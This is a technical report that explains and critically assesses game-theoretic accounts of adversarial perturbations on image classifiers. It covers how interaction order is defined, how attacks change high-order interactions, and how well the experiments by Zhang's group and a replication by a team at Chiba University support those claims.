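# Adversarial perturbations, their transfer between models, and the order of feature interactions

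## Adversarial perturbations and the order of an interaction

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that turns a photograph into a score for each of a fixed list of categories. An attacker can change the pixels of a bird photograph by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier then gives its highest score to "bicycle". Often the same altered photograph also fools a second network that the attacker never had access to. Researchers call this transfer, and it matters in practice because attackers can prepare the photograph on their own model.

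Researchers disagree about why such small changes work. Some attribute it to the near-linear behaviour of networks, others to the geometry of high-dimensional data, and others to a reliance on features that predict the category well but flip under a slight change. This report covers a different approach, developed mostly by Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, that uses game theory. It treats the parts of an image as players and the network's output as their joint reward, then measures how much of the reward comes from players acting together. An interaction is the difference between the players' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects.

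Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) claim in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* that attacks fool a network mainly by changing its high-order interactions, which are joint effects that depend on much of the image at once. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) claim in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* that a perturbation transfers better when its parts interact less with each other, and they penalize those interactions to make attacks that transfer. We call these the order claim and the transfer claim, respectively.

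If attacks work through high-order interactions, a model that relies on low-order ones should be harder to fool. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) draws this conclusion. Whether it is right depends first on which of two meanings of "order" is used.

### Computing a perturbation and moving it to another model

An attack needs a size limit, since otherwise the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. The most common limit, L∞, caps the change to each pixel value at some number ε. Ren and colleagues set ε to 32/255, so no pixel value moves by more than 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Another limit, L2, caps the length of the whole perturbation, treated as one long vector, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest change little. Wang and colleagues stopped all the attacks they compared at the same L2 length,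 because larger perturbations have different interactions and a comparison across sizes would be unfair.

To find a good perturbation within the limit, the attacker uses the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel changes. A single-step attack computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and moves along it in one stride. A multi-step attack moves a short way, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. Wang and colleagues write the two, in an idealised form, as

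single-step: δ = α T ∇ℓ(x)

multi-step: δ = α [∇ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x + δ₁) + … + ∇ℓ(x + δ_{T−1})]

where x is the clean image, ℓ the loss, α the step size, T the number of steps and δ_t the perturbation after t steps. The factor T in the single-step formula makes the two perturbations roughly equal in size. In the multi-step sum, every gradient after the opening one belongs to an image that the attack has already altered, so the change to one pixel depends on what the attack has done to the others. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard multi-step attack; after each step it brings the perturbation back inside the size limit. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong category.

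Computing these gradients requires access to the inside of a model. An attacker without that access falls back on transfer, computing the perturbation on a source model and submitting the altered image to the target model. The attack that works best on the source does not always transfer best. Wang and colleagues start from a 2019 finding by Xie and colleagues that multi-step attacks tend to overfit the source and so transfer worse than single-step ones. They then argue that multi-step perturbations also have larger interactions among their parts, on average. The transfer claim began as a guess that these two facts are related.

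The main defense against adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the current version of the model and trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. Models trained this way resist attacks much better than ordinary ones, so comparing the two is a natural way to test a theory of robustness.

### Masking, and what one unit adds

Treating an image as a game requires knowing what the network would output if only some of the players were present. The players are units of the image. Let N be the set of all n units. Using single pixels as units would give too many subsets to consider, so Ren and colleagues cut each image into a 16 by 16 grid and treat the 256 cells as units. For any subset S of the units, v(S) is the network's output when the cells in S are left as they are and the rest are masked, which means overwritten with a baseline value that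 stands for absence. In their experiments, v(S) is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category, and the baseline is the average value over many images. So v(N) is the output on the whole image, and v(∅) is the output when everything is masked.

The choice of baseline is a weakness of the method. A patch of average colour is still an input to the model, and a different filler gives different values of v. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) call the choice of the best baseline an open problem, and they learn baseline values near the mean that make the resulting explanation as short as possible. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) also addresses this question. The study behind the order claim repeated one experiment with zeros instead of averages and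 reached the same conclusion, which is somewhat reassuring.

Another difficulty remains whichever filler is used. When S is small, the network receives an almost blank picture, quite unlike the photographs in its training data, whereas when S contains nearly every unit, it receives an almost ordinary photograph. A study that compares effects measured with few units present to effects measured with many is therefore also comparing very different kinds of input.

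With v in hand, one can ask what a single unit contributes. Lloyd Shapley's answer, from 1953, is to let the units join one at a time in a random order and to record how much v rises at the moment unit i joins. The average rise over all possible orderings is the Shapley value of i:

φ(i) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The Shapley values of all the units add up to v(N) − v(∅), so they divide the whole reward with nothing left over.

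### Interactions and context order

A list of Shapley values hides who works with whom. In the sentence "he is a green hand", an example from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, the words "green" and "hand" identify a novice only jointly. To capture this for two units i and j, given that the units in S are already present, define

Δv(i,j,S) = v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

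This is what i adds when j is present, minus what i adds when j is absent. If the two effects add up, Δv is zero. A positive value means that the units reinforce each other, and a negative value means that they interfere with each other.

The set S is the context, and Δv can differ a great deal from one context to the next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, a short paper that sets out the measure, use two eyes as their example: how the eyes work together depends on whether there is a face around them. They therefore sort contexts by size. The interaction of context order m is the average of Δv over all contexts of exactly m other units:

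I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = mean of Δv(i,j,S) over all S ⊆ N∖{i,j} with |S| = m

Here m runs from 0, where no units other than i and j are present, to n − 2, where all the others are. Averaging over all values of m gives the Shapley interaction index I(i,j), an older measure due to Grabisch and Roubens. It equals the change in one unit's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present. As Deng and colleagues point out, low-order and high-order interactions thus describe the same pair with different numbers of other units present.

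The output of the network can now be written exactly in terms of these quantities:

v(N) = v(∅) + Σᵢ [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ Σₘ [(n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1))] · I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j)

The pair sum runs over ordered pairs, so (1,2) and (2,1) both count. The weights come from the average contribution of unit i when exactly k others are present. Going from k = m to k = m + 1 changes this contribution by the average of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) over all partners j. An interaction of order m therefore enters the contributions from k = m + 1 to k = n − 1, a total of n − 1 − m times. The Shapley value averages over the n possible values of k, and each step averages over n − 1 partners, hence the division by n(n − 1).

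The weights fall steadily as m grows. With 256 units, an interaction at m = 0 counts 255 times as much towards the output as one of equal size at m = 254. A large change in a high-order interaction may therefore change the output little, so it helps to check whether a study reports raw or weighted interactions.

We can apply this decomposition to an attack by writing it for the clean image and for the perturbed one, then taking the difference. The term v(∅) cancels because a fully masked image is the same in both cases. Ren and colleagues also drop the single-unit terms, reasoning that one unit on its own usually matters little. The remaining terms split the attacking utility, which is the distance the perturbation moves the output in the attacker's favour, by context order. The order claim is about which context orders the changes lie in.

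### Four units worked through

Take an image with four units. The output v starts at 0, gains 1 if units 1 and 2 are both present, and gains 2 more if all four are present. So v(N) = 3.

For units 1 and 2 with no context, Δv = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Δv is also 1 when the context is unit 3 or unit 4 alone. With both as context, Δv = 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3, since the full image loses both gains if either unit 1 or unit 2 is removed. The interaction of this pair is therefore 1, 1 and 3 at m = 0, 1 and 2. For units 3 and 4, the interaction is non-zero only at m = 2, where Δv = 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2. The four mixed pairs, such as 1 and 3, have the same values as units 3 and 4.

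Now suppose that an attack destroys the four-unit pattern and leaves the two-unit pattern alone.

| | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for each ordered pair | 3/12 | 2/12 | 1/12 |
| Units 1 and 2, clean image | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Each of the other five pairs, clean image | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Units 1 and 2, after the attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other five pairs, after the attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

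For the clean image, the terms of the decomposition should sum to v(N) = 3. The pair of units 1 and 2 contributes 3/12 + 2/12 + 3/12 = 8/12, which doubles to 4/3 because the pair is counted in both orders. Each of the other five pairs contributes 2/12, which doubles to 1/3, for a total of 5/3. The terms for single units and for the blank image are all zero, so the sum is 4/3 + 5/3 = 3. After the attack, the same calculation gives 2 × (3/12 + 2/12 + 1/12) = 1, which is also the expected value.

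For units 1 and 2, the attack changes only the m = 2 value, from 3 to 1, and the other pairs also change only at m = 2, the highest context order. This is a small example of the order claim, because the attack fools the model through a joint effect of the whole image.

### The two meanings of order

A change at high context order does not imply that the attack hit a large pattern. Explaining why requires a measure of pattern size.

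John Harsanyi, another game theorist, supplied one. The Harsanyi dividend of a set S is

w(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

The alternating signs remove from v(S) whatever smaller sets inside S already account for, leaving the extra effect that appears only when all of S is present. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", which Ren and colleagues use in their work on sparse concepts, the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly push the output towards the meaning "calm down". Masking any one of the three removes this effect. The dividend isolates such AND-type patterns. For a function that outputs a fixed value when all the units in one set are present and zero otherwise, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) gives that set the full value as its dividend and every other set zero.

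Pattern size is the number of units that must all be present for such an effect to appear. The four-unit image has two patterns, {1,2} with dividend 1 and {1,2,3,4} with dividend 2. The set {1,2,3} has an output of 1 but a dividend of 0, because that output comes entirely from {1,2}. The dividends of all patterns plus v(∅) add up to v(N). The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the pattern's members, so unit 1 gets 1/2 + 2/4 = 1 and unit 3 gets 2/4.

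Some papers call pattern size "order" as well, and this is where the trouble starts. Δv(i,j,S) is the sum of the dividends of all patterns that contain i and j and otherwise only units from S. As the context grows, more patterns join the sum and none ever leave it. Zhang and colleagues put this into a formula in the dropout paper:

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = Σ from k = 0 to m of C(m,k) · a⁽ᵏ⁾(i,j)

where a⁽ᵏ⁾(i,j) is the average dividend of the patterns made of i, j and k further units, and C(m,k) is the number of ways to pick k units out of m. For units 1 and 2 in the example these averages are 1, 0 and 2, and the formula gives back 1, 1 and 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

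The two-unit pattern, the smallest possible, contributes 1 at every context order, so it accounts for a third of the value at the highest order. If an attack removed that pattern and left the large one intact, the interaction of units 1 and 2 would fall by 1 at every order, from 1, 1, 3 to 0, 0, 2.

Changes to patterns of exactly two units affect the low orders as well as the high ones, but this soon stops being true as patterns get larger. A pattern with k units besides i and j counts only in contexts that contain all k of them, and with 256 units the share of such contexts is C(m,k)/C(254,k). A pattern of seven units, less than 3% of the image, is complete in about 3% of contexts at m = 128 and in about 80% at m = 243. An attack that removed only seven-unit patterns would therefore leave the low orders almost unchanged and cause a steep drop at the high ones. A pattern that covers half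 the image is complete in only about one context in 2,300 even at m = 243, so such patterns would have to be very strong or very numerous to show up there at all.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the measure, call the order-m value a "mixture" of interactions of different orders in their technical note. With a context of two units a and b, this value includes interactions among {i,j}, {i,j,a}, {i,j,b} and {i,j,a,b}. They also define a purified version that keeps only patterns of one size. Yet in the introduction to the same note, they write that the order reflects the scale of the patterns the network encodes, which fits only the purified version. The later robustness studies use the mixed version. *MogaNet* (2022), a paper on the design of image-recognition networks, borrows the measure and correctly describes order as the scale of the context. But Ren and colleagues equate high-order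 interactions with "complex and large-scale visual concepts" when they explain what attacks disturb. Their measure supports only the weaker claim that attacks disturb joint effects visible when most of the image is present.

### Two games that share one formula

The order claim and the transfer claim both depend on Δv, but their players are different, which is a reason not to treat them as one theory.

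In the input game, the players are parts of the image, each either shown or masked. Everything above concerns this game. To study an attack, one computes the interactions for both the clean image and the perturbed image and compares them.

In the perturbation game, the players are parts of the perturbation, each either added to the image or left out. Wang and colleagues define v(S) as the highest score among the wrong categories minus the score of the correct one when only the parts in S are added. Leaving a part out sets its perturbation to zero, so with no players the image is clean, and there is no need to choose how to represent an absent player. A positive interaction here means that two parts of the perturbation do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone. The transfer claim concerns the average of the Shapley interaction index over all pairs, which combines all context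 orders, and it does not involve order in either sense.

Neither claim implies the other. For example, suppose the attacker changes only unit 4 of the four-unit image, and this destroys the four-unit pattern. The whole change in the input game is then at the highest context order, which is consistent with the order claim, but there are no interactions in the perturbation game because only one player has any effect.

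For the other direction, take an image whose only pattern is {1,2}, which contributes 1 to the output, and suppose that the pattern remains after a small change to either unit but not after changes to both. In the perturbation game, the two changes interact strongly, since neither affects the output alone but together they lower it by 1. In the input game, changing both units reduces their interaction from 1 to 0 at every context order.

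In real networks, the two games might still be linked, with perturbations whose parts interact strongly also being the ones that disturb high-order interactions in the image. Such a link would partly justify the group in presenting both results as parts of one system of explanation, but only measurements on networks could establish it, because the definitions do not imply it.

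## Which interactions change when an image classifier is attacked

The order claim comes from *Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness*, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2021. They compared clean and perturbed images in the input game, one context order at a time.

### The experiment

Ren and colleagues tested six image classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet50-4, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. All six are convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. Each had a standard version, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and an adversarially trained version. The team also tested a standard PointNet++, which classifies 3D shapes represented as point clouds.

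The team ran untargeted and targeted PGD attacks with an L∞ limit of 32/255 and a step size of 2/255. The target was the wrong category that the untargeted attack had reached. Since a strong attack should change interactions more than a weak one, the team adjusted the perturbations so that each had an attacking utility of about 8. For an untargeted attack, the utility is the drop in the correct category's score, which is the network's raw output for that category before scores are converted into probabilities. For a targeted attack, it is the increase in the target category's score relative to the correct category's.

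Ren and colleagues divided each image into 256 grid cells and defined v(S) as the log-probability of the correct category. An exact calculation would need far too many contexts, so they sampled 200 random pairs of cells and, for each pair and each context order m, 100 random contexts. They report orders from m = 0.1n to m = 0.95n, or about 26 to 243 other cells. They averaged the results over pairs and images, so positive and negative values could cancel.

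### The fall at high orders

In the standard ResNet-18 under the untargeted attack, the average interaction at order m = 0.95n fell from 0.01 to −0.059, while interactions of orders below 0.5n fell only a little. The change of sign means that two cells that slightly reinforced each other on the clean image interfere with each other on the attacked image. High-order interactions also fell in the other networks, including the adversarially trained ones.

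Ren and colleagues repeated the calculation with a wrong category in v. High-order interactions rose markedly for the attack's target category, and usually rose for the wrong categories taken together. This is weaker support than it looks, because the probabilities of all categories add up to one, so the other categories gain whatever the correct one loses. If the loss appears only when most of the image is visible, the gain will too.

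They also varied the strength of the attack, running PGD on ResNet-18 for 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. The change grew from 0.23 to 0.61 at m = 0.95n and from 0.05 to 0.15 at m = 0.7n. They report correlations of at least 0.96 between the number of steps and the change, but this is weak evidence because there are only four points and they all increase. The ratio between the two changes is more informative. It stayed between 4 and 4.6 at every strength, so the pattern does not depend on one particular attack setting.

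### What an average over pairs can show

Averaging over pairs discards most of what one would like to know about interactions. To see why, let V(k) be the average output over all sets of exactly k units. If we pick i, j and a context S of size m at random, then S ∪ {i,j} is a random set of m + 2 units, S ∪ {i} is a random set of m + 1 units, and S is a random set of m units. The average of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) over all pairs is therefore

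V(m + 2) − 2V(m + 1) + V(m)

This is the second difference of V, which measures how sharply the curve of V bends at that point. In the four-unit image from the worked example, V(2), V(3) and V(4) are 1/6, 1/2 and 3, so the formula gives 3 − 1 + 1/6 = 13/6 at m = 2. Averaging the six clean-image values at that order also gives (3 + 5 × 2)/6 = 13/6.

The averages in the study describe a single curve, the network's log-probability for the correct category as more of the image is uncovered. They don't show which cells act together. The study found that uncovering a perturbed image at first helps the network about as much as uncovering a clean one, and that the gains shrink as the image nears completion.

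That is still a real finding, because in the actual networks the damage from the attack grows faster as the last cells become visible. If the damage grew in proportion to the number of visible cells, the gap between the two curves would widen at a constant rate and the average interaction would not change at any order. All the damage would then be in the single-unit terms, which the study sets aside.

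But low-order interactions in standard networks may look stable partly because the network recognises little from so small a part of the image, and this may explain some of the acceleration. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that a convolutional network had zero accuracy on ImageNet photographs when a random 80% of each image was hidden. A context order of 0.2n hides about the same share. If the network cannot recognise the clean image at that point, an attack has no correct answer to change. The comparison is rough because the two studies hide parts of the image in different ways. A larger context also contains more of the perturbation, which by itself would make high orders more sensitive.

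The size of the reported changes is hard to reconcile with the same formula. If the changes in ResNet-18 for orders from 0.1n to 0.95n all have the same sign, their weighted sum is roughly 120. Adding the single-unit terms and the orders outside this range should give the fall in the log-probability of the correct category. The attack lowered that category's raw score by only 8. The log-probability can fall by more than that because the other categories' scores rise, but they would have to rise by more than 100 to account for the difference.

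The sampled pairs may have interacted far more strongly than a typical pair does, as neighbouring cells might. Alternatively, the omitted terms may be large and of the opposite sign, in which case Ren and colleagues should not have dropped them. The run with varied attack strength adds to the doubt, because its change at 0.95n after only four steps is more than three times the 0.069 of the main experiment. It seems safest to rely on the comparison between orders and put little weight on the absolute sizes.

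### How much each order moves the output

These comparisons leave out the weights in the decomposition, which shrink as the order m rises. With n = 256 units, a change in the interaction at m = 0.1n moves the output about nineteen times as much as an equal change at m = 0.95n.

Ren and colleagues plot both raw and weighted changes, but they give a numerical breakdown by order only for the raw ones. For each of eleven orders in ResNet-18, they list the absolute change as a share of the total across all eleven. In the standard network, m = 0.95n accounts for 38.3% and m = 0.1n for 0.3%. In the adversarially trained network, the shares are 16.0% and 1.6%. One can estimate the weighted shares by multiplying each figure by its weight and interpolating linearly between the listed orders.

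| Context order | Standard, raw | Standard, weighted | Adversarially trained, raw | Adversarially trained, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n to 0.5n | 8% | 23% | 30% | 52% |
| 0.5n to 0.8n | 33% | 48% | 42% | 39% |
| 0.8n to 0.95n | 59% | 29% | 28% | 9% |

These estimates assume that the changes at all eleven orders go in the same direction, which absolute values cannot confirm.

The weights make a large difference. In the standard network, orders above 0.8n account for 59% of the raw change but only 29% of the change in output, and the largest share of the output change comes from contexts of between half and four fifths of the image. About 77% of the weighted change occurs where more than half the image is visible, so the order claim holds if "high" means more than half, but not if it means nearly the whole image. The run with varied attack strength gives a similar result. After 32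 steps, the raw change at 0.95n is four times the change at 0.7n, but its effect on the output is only about 0.6 times as large.

### Adversarially trained networks

In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, about half of the weighted change lies below m = 0.5n. Ren and colleagues likewise report that high-order interactions are still sensitive across their adversarially trained networks, but low and middle orders account for more of the attacking utility than in standard networks. They found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 trained for randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to the input and provides a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations.

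In a few networks, the attacks even raised low-order interactions. The team explains this as a trade-off, since the weighted changes must add up to the total change in output and a larger fall at high orders can offset a rise at low ones. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not explain why a particular network has one split between orders rather than another.

In standard networks, attacks change low-order interactions little, and Ren and colleagues call these interactions "naturally robust to attacks". But in the networks that resist attacks best, attacks do much of their damage through low- and middle-order interactions, so low-order interactions can't be assumed to be safe.

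Perturbation size may also confound the comparison, because lowering the score by 8 takes a larger perturbation for a robust network than for a standard one. Ren and colleagues do not give the sizes for this experiment, but in another test they attacked both kinds of ResNet-18 under the same limit, and the average L2 length of the perturbation was 9.72 for the standard network and 18.69 for the adversarially trained one. A larger perturbation may damage the network's answer even when much of the image is masked, which would shift the change towards low orders whatever the network had learned. Matching perturbations by length as well as by utility would help to separate the effect of perturbation size from the effect of what the network learned.

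### The disentanglement ratio

Ren and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of network with a new quantity, the disentanglement ratio. For one pair of units in one image, it is

|mean of Δv(i,j,S)| / mean of |Δv(i,j,S)|

where both means run over contexts S of size m. D⁽ᵐ⁾ is the average of this ratio over pairs and images. If a pair has the same kind of effect in every context, always reinforcing or always interfering, the ratio is 1. If positive and negative effects cancel, it is 0. Suppose that four contexts give the values 2, 2, −1 and −1. Their mean is 0.5 and the mean of their absolute values is 1.5, so the ratio is 1/3.

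The team found higher ratios in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones, especially at low orders. They conclude that low-order interactions in adversarially trained networks are more specific to one category, and that this specificity makes the networks robust. Their argument assumes that high-order interactions are built from low-order ones. In their example, an image shows a peacock in a green garden. If the small parts of the image are already clearly classified as peacock, an attacker will struggle to combine them into a large bicycle pattern. The attacker then has to change the low-order interactions, because the high-order ones are hard to change.

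This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the ratio does not establish it, partly because it does not measure how large the interactions are. A pair that raises the log-probability of "peacock" by a millionth in every context gets the maximum ratio of 1, while a pair that raises it by 3 in most contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest gets a lower ratio. A network could therefore have very consistent low-order interactions that hardly affect its answers.

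The ratio also uses the output for one category at a time. It shows whether a pair acts consistently on "peacock", but not whether the same pair acts just as consistently on "turkey". Showing that an interaction is specific to a category would require comparing its effects across categories.

The larger gap is that Ren and colleagues' data do not show whether a higher ratio makes a network more robust. Their data show that robustness and consistent low-order interactions occur together in adversarially trained networks, but adversarial training changes many other things about a network at the same time. They did not raise the ratio by some other means and check whether robustness followed, or test whether, among networks trained in the same way, those with higher ratios resist attacks better. The peacock story is one of several explanations that fit their data.

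Some researchers have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers, which let every patch of an image draw on every other patch. *Patch-Fool* (2022) describes a common view that transformers resist attacks better because they capture global interactions, while convolutional networks depend on vulnerable local features. *Patch-Fool* disputes that transformers are more robust at all and attributes the impression to attacks that are poorly suited to them. "Global" here does not mean high context order, so the two views do not flatly contradict each other. Still, the dispute is a reason to be wary of inferring a network's robustness from whether it uses local or global features.

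### Dropping pixels from perturbed images

If attacks work through high-order interactions, removing those interactions should undo some of the damage. Ren and colleagues tested this by dropping pixels. They attacked ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly and stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded. Then they dropped 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels at random, filled each gap with the average of the surrounding pixels, and counted how many images the network now classified correctly. For comparison, they used cutout to mask one solid square with sides half as long as the image's, or 25% of the pixels.

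| Share of perturbed images corrected | Cutout (25%) | 10% dropped | 20% dropped | 30% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 7.12% | 19.62% | 35.55% | 44.14% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 10.63% | 28.53% | 45.53% | 52.33% |
| DenseNet-161, standard | 11.32% | 27.16% | 46.15% | 56.35% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 23.92% | 22.46% | 33.78% | 39.18% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 24.27% | 23.23% | 35.23% | 41.54% |
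| DenseNet-161, adversarially trained | 35.65% | 24.65% | 39.25% | 45.74% |

Ren and colleagues correctly observe that if only k units remain, no pair can have a context of more than k − 2 others. Dropping a share α of the units therefore removes every interaction above order (1 − α)n − 2 from the output. By their own formula, a remaining interaction of order m also loses a fraction of about α/(1 − m/n) of its contribution. With 30% of the units dropped, that is 30% at the lowest order and 60% at m = 0.5n. Dropping pixels therefore weakens interactions of every order and affects high orders most, but the loss at low orders is larger than the slight effect Ren and colleagues describe.

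The comparison with cutout counts against this explanation. Cutout hides a quarter of the image, so by the same argument it removes all interactions of order above about 0.75n, while dropping 10% of the pixels removes only those above about 0.9n. If the explanation were right, cutout would correct more images. In the standard ResNet-18, it corrected 7.12%, while the 10% drop corrected 19.62%. Ren and colleagues take the success of random dropping to mean that removing high-order interactions is a more essential defense than cutout, even though their argument implies that cutout removes more of these interactions.

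The number of perturbed pixels removed does not explain the results either. Dropping 20% of the pixels removes less of the perturbation than cutout does, yet it corrected five times as many images. The results seem to depend on how the gaps are spread and filled. A solid square can hide the bird's head and leaves the perturbation untouched everywhere else. Scattered gaps leave the bird easy to see, and filling them with averages of nearby pixels smooths away some of the fine pattern that the attack added. This procedure is close to ordinary image denoising. The images were also easier to correct because each attack had stopped at its first success, leaving the image only just on the wrong side of the boundary between two categories.

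A better test would keep the bird equally visible in every condition, for instance by restoring a random 30% of the pixels to their original values. This would remove the same share of the perturbation as dropping pixels does, but without masking any of the photograph, so comparing the two results would show how much the masking contributes. Without such a control, the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing interactions from the effect of losing the perturbation.

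The adversarially trained networks fit the order claim somewhat better. Dropping 30% of the pixels helped them less than it helped the standard networks, as expected if attacks on them depend less on high orders. But the table is also compatible with the explanation that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks are smoother, so local averaging removes less of them.

### Detection, recovery and image rank

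Ren and colleagues use the order claim to explain several other methods and observations, including a detector by Yang and colleagues. The detector masks one unit of the full image at a time and flags images where the changes in output look abnormal. The change from masking unit i equals its single-unit effect plus the average, over all partners j, of the sum of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) over every order m. All orders count equally in this sum, so the raw changes at high orders affect the detector in full, even though the weights shrink them in the output. The derivation is sound and gives a good reason to look for attacks by masking one unit of an almost complete image.

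*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (2021), which shares authors with the study, goes further and lists many defenses as methods that remove high-order interactions. The pixel-dropping results do not support such a broad claim.

To test whether an attacked image can be recovered, Ren and colleagues ran a second attack on it, this time towards the correct category. The average L2 distance from the original image rose from 9.72 to 13.57 in the standard ResNet-18, but fell from 18.69 to 11.45 in the adversarially trained version. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 showed the same pattern. Ren and colleagues attribute this to low-order interactions, which they expect to vary less between contexts and so be easier to restore. A simpler explanation is that the gradient of an adversarially trained network changes less from one point to the next, so steps back towards the correct category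 roughly retrace the steps away from it. The experiment did not measure interactions before and after recovery, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Image rank measures how much fine detail an image contains. Singular value decomposition writes an image as a sum of simple layers, and keeping only the strongest ones gives a low-rank version without the fine detail. Reducing images to a quarter of their full rank raised high-order interactions much more in perturbed images than in clean ones. Reducing the rank further, to a sixteenth, changed both low-order and high-order interactions. The team concludes that high-order interactions separate clean images from perturbed ones better than rank does. The result is equally consistent with the perturbation being made of fine detail, so that removing the detail removes the attack and the interactions therefore recover.

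In a similar comparison with image frequency, the interactions again separate the two groups better. But interactions are computed from the network's output, which the attack is designed to change, while the frequency measure uses only the pixels of an image that looks almost unchanged.

### The mutual-information proposition

Ren and colleagues write that they "partially prove" the order claim. The proof concerns entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the network puts all its probability on one category and greatest when it spreads it evenly. They replace the v of the experiments with

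v̂(S) = H(Y | X_S)

the average entropy of the network's answer Y over many images when only the units in S are visible. They then show that the interaction of order m equals the average of a conditional mutual information between unit i, unit j and the answer, given a context of m units. Roughly, this is the information about the answer that the two units share once the context is known. (The published proof flips the sign of the entropy in its second line, but the identity holds with a consistent convention.)

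The identity is correct, but it contains nothing about attacks. The conclusion about sensitivity depends entirely on the paper's further claim that a larger context includes more perturbed units and so is affected more by the perturbation. That claim would apply to any network.

The change of v matters too. The team acknowledges the difference and argues that log-probability and entropy move in opposite directions, at least while the network's answer is correct. But a successful attack makes the answer wrong. Suppose that a network gives 95% to "bird" on the clean image and 95% to "bicycle" on the perturbed one, with the remaining 5% spread in the same way. The log-probability of "bird" has fallen sharply, but the entropy is unchanged. So the two quantities need not move in opposite directions on the images that the proposition is meant to explain.

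Even on correctly classified images, the sign of an interaction means something different for entropy than for log-probability. A positive interaction in log-probability means that two units reinforce each other, whereas a positive interaction in entropy means that they are partly redundant, because each removes less uncertainty when the other is present. The claim about interaction order therefore has to be supported by the experiments.

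### An independent test

The best independent evidence comes from Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022) at Chiba University. In *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, they used the same definition of context order as the original study but changed most of the rest of the experimental setup. They defined v as the log-odds of the correct category, log(P/(1 − P)). Their attack was I-FGSM, another multi-step method, with a limit of 16/255, half that of the original study. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, and two vision transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Ti, on fifty ImageNet images.

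For each order, they also plotted the median and quartiles of Δv(i,j,S) over many pairs, contexts and images. A wide gap between the quartiles means that many pairs interact strongly, whether they reinforce or interfere. The averages of Ren and colleagues are second differences of average outputs, so they cannot show this.

On images that the attack caused the model to misclassify, high-order interactions became much stronger, and their distribution shifted towards negative values. This shift matches the fall that Ren and colleagues found. Most results also held for the transformers, with a stronger contrast. Sumiyasu and colleagues interpret the changes as the attack creating spurious features out of complex cooperation between pixels, whereas Ren and colleagues emphasise the damage to features of the correct category more.

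The Chiba team also examined two other kinds of error. Clean photographs that ResNet-18 misclassified had about the same distribution of interactions as those it classified correctly, so the high-order change does not occur with every mistake. In Swin-T, however, the lowest-order interactions tended to be positive for correctly classified clean images and negative for misclassified ones, so low orders can matter a great deal to whether a network is right.

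The other errors came from photographs covered in heavy artificial fog, which moderately strengthened high-order interactions and weakened low-order and middle-order ones. Since fog is not designed to fool a classifier, this suggests that some of the high-order change under attack is a general response to a degraded image. Attacks seem to differ from fog in that they strengthen high-order interactions more and weaken low-order ones less.

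Fifty images are a small sample, and the analysis uses raw interactions, so it also can't show how much each order moves the output. Still, a second team has now reproduced the basic observation with a different v, a weaker limit on the attack and a different family of networks. Other independent repetitions are hard to find. Deng and colleagues cite the original finding in support of their own robustness experiments, but they measured accuracy under attack, which doesn't show which interactions the attack changed.

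## How sensitivity to random noise grows with order

Experiments on attacked images show that interactions change most when much of the image is visible, but they do not explain why. Zhang's group has proposed a mathematical explanation that starts from random noise instead of attacks. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (Qihan Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2023) and *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argue that larger patterns, which they call higher-order, respond less stably to noise. (Qihan Ren is a different researcher from Jie Ren, who led the study behind the order claim.)

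### The variance theorem

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise ε_i, with standard deviation σ, to each unit x_i of an input with n units. For the proof, Ren and colleagues set each unit's baseline at the same distance τ from its actual value, toward its average, so that masking shifts all units equally far.

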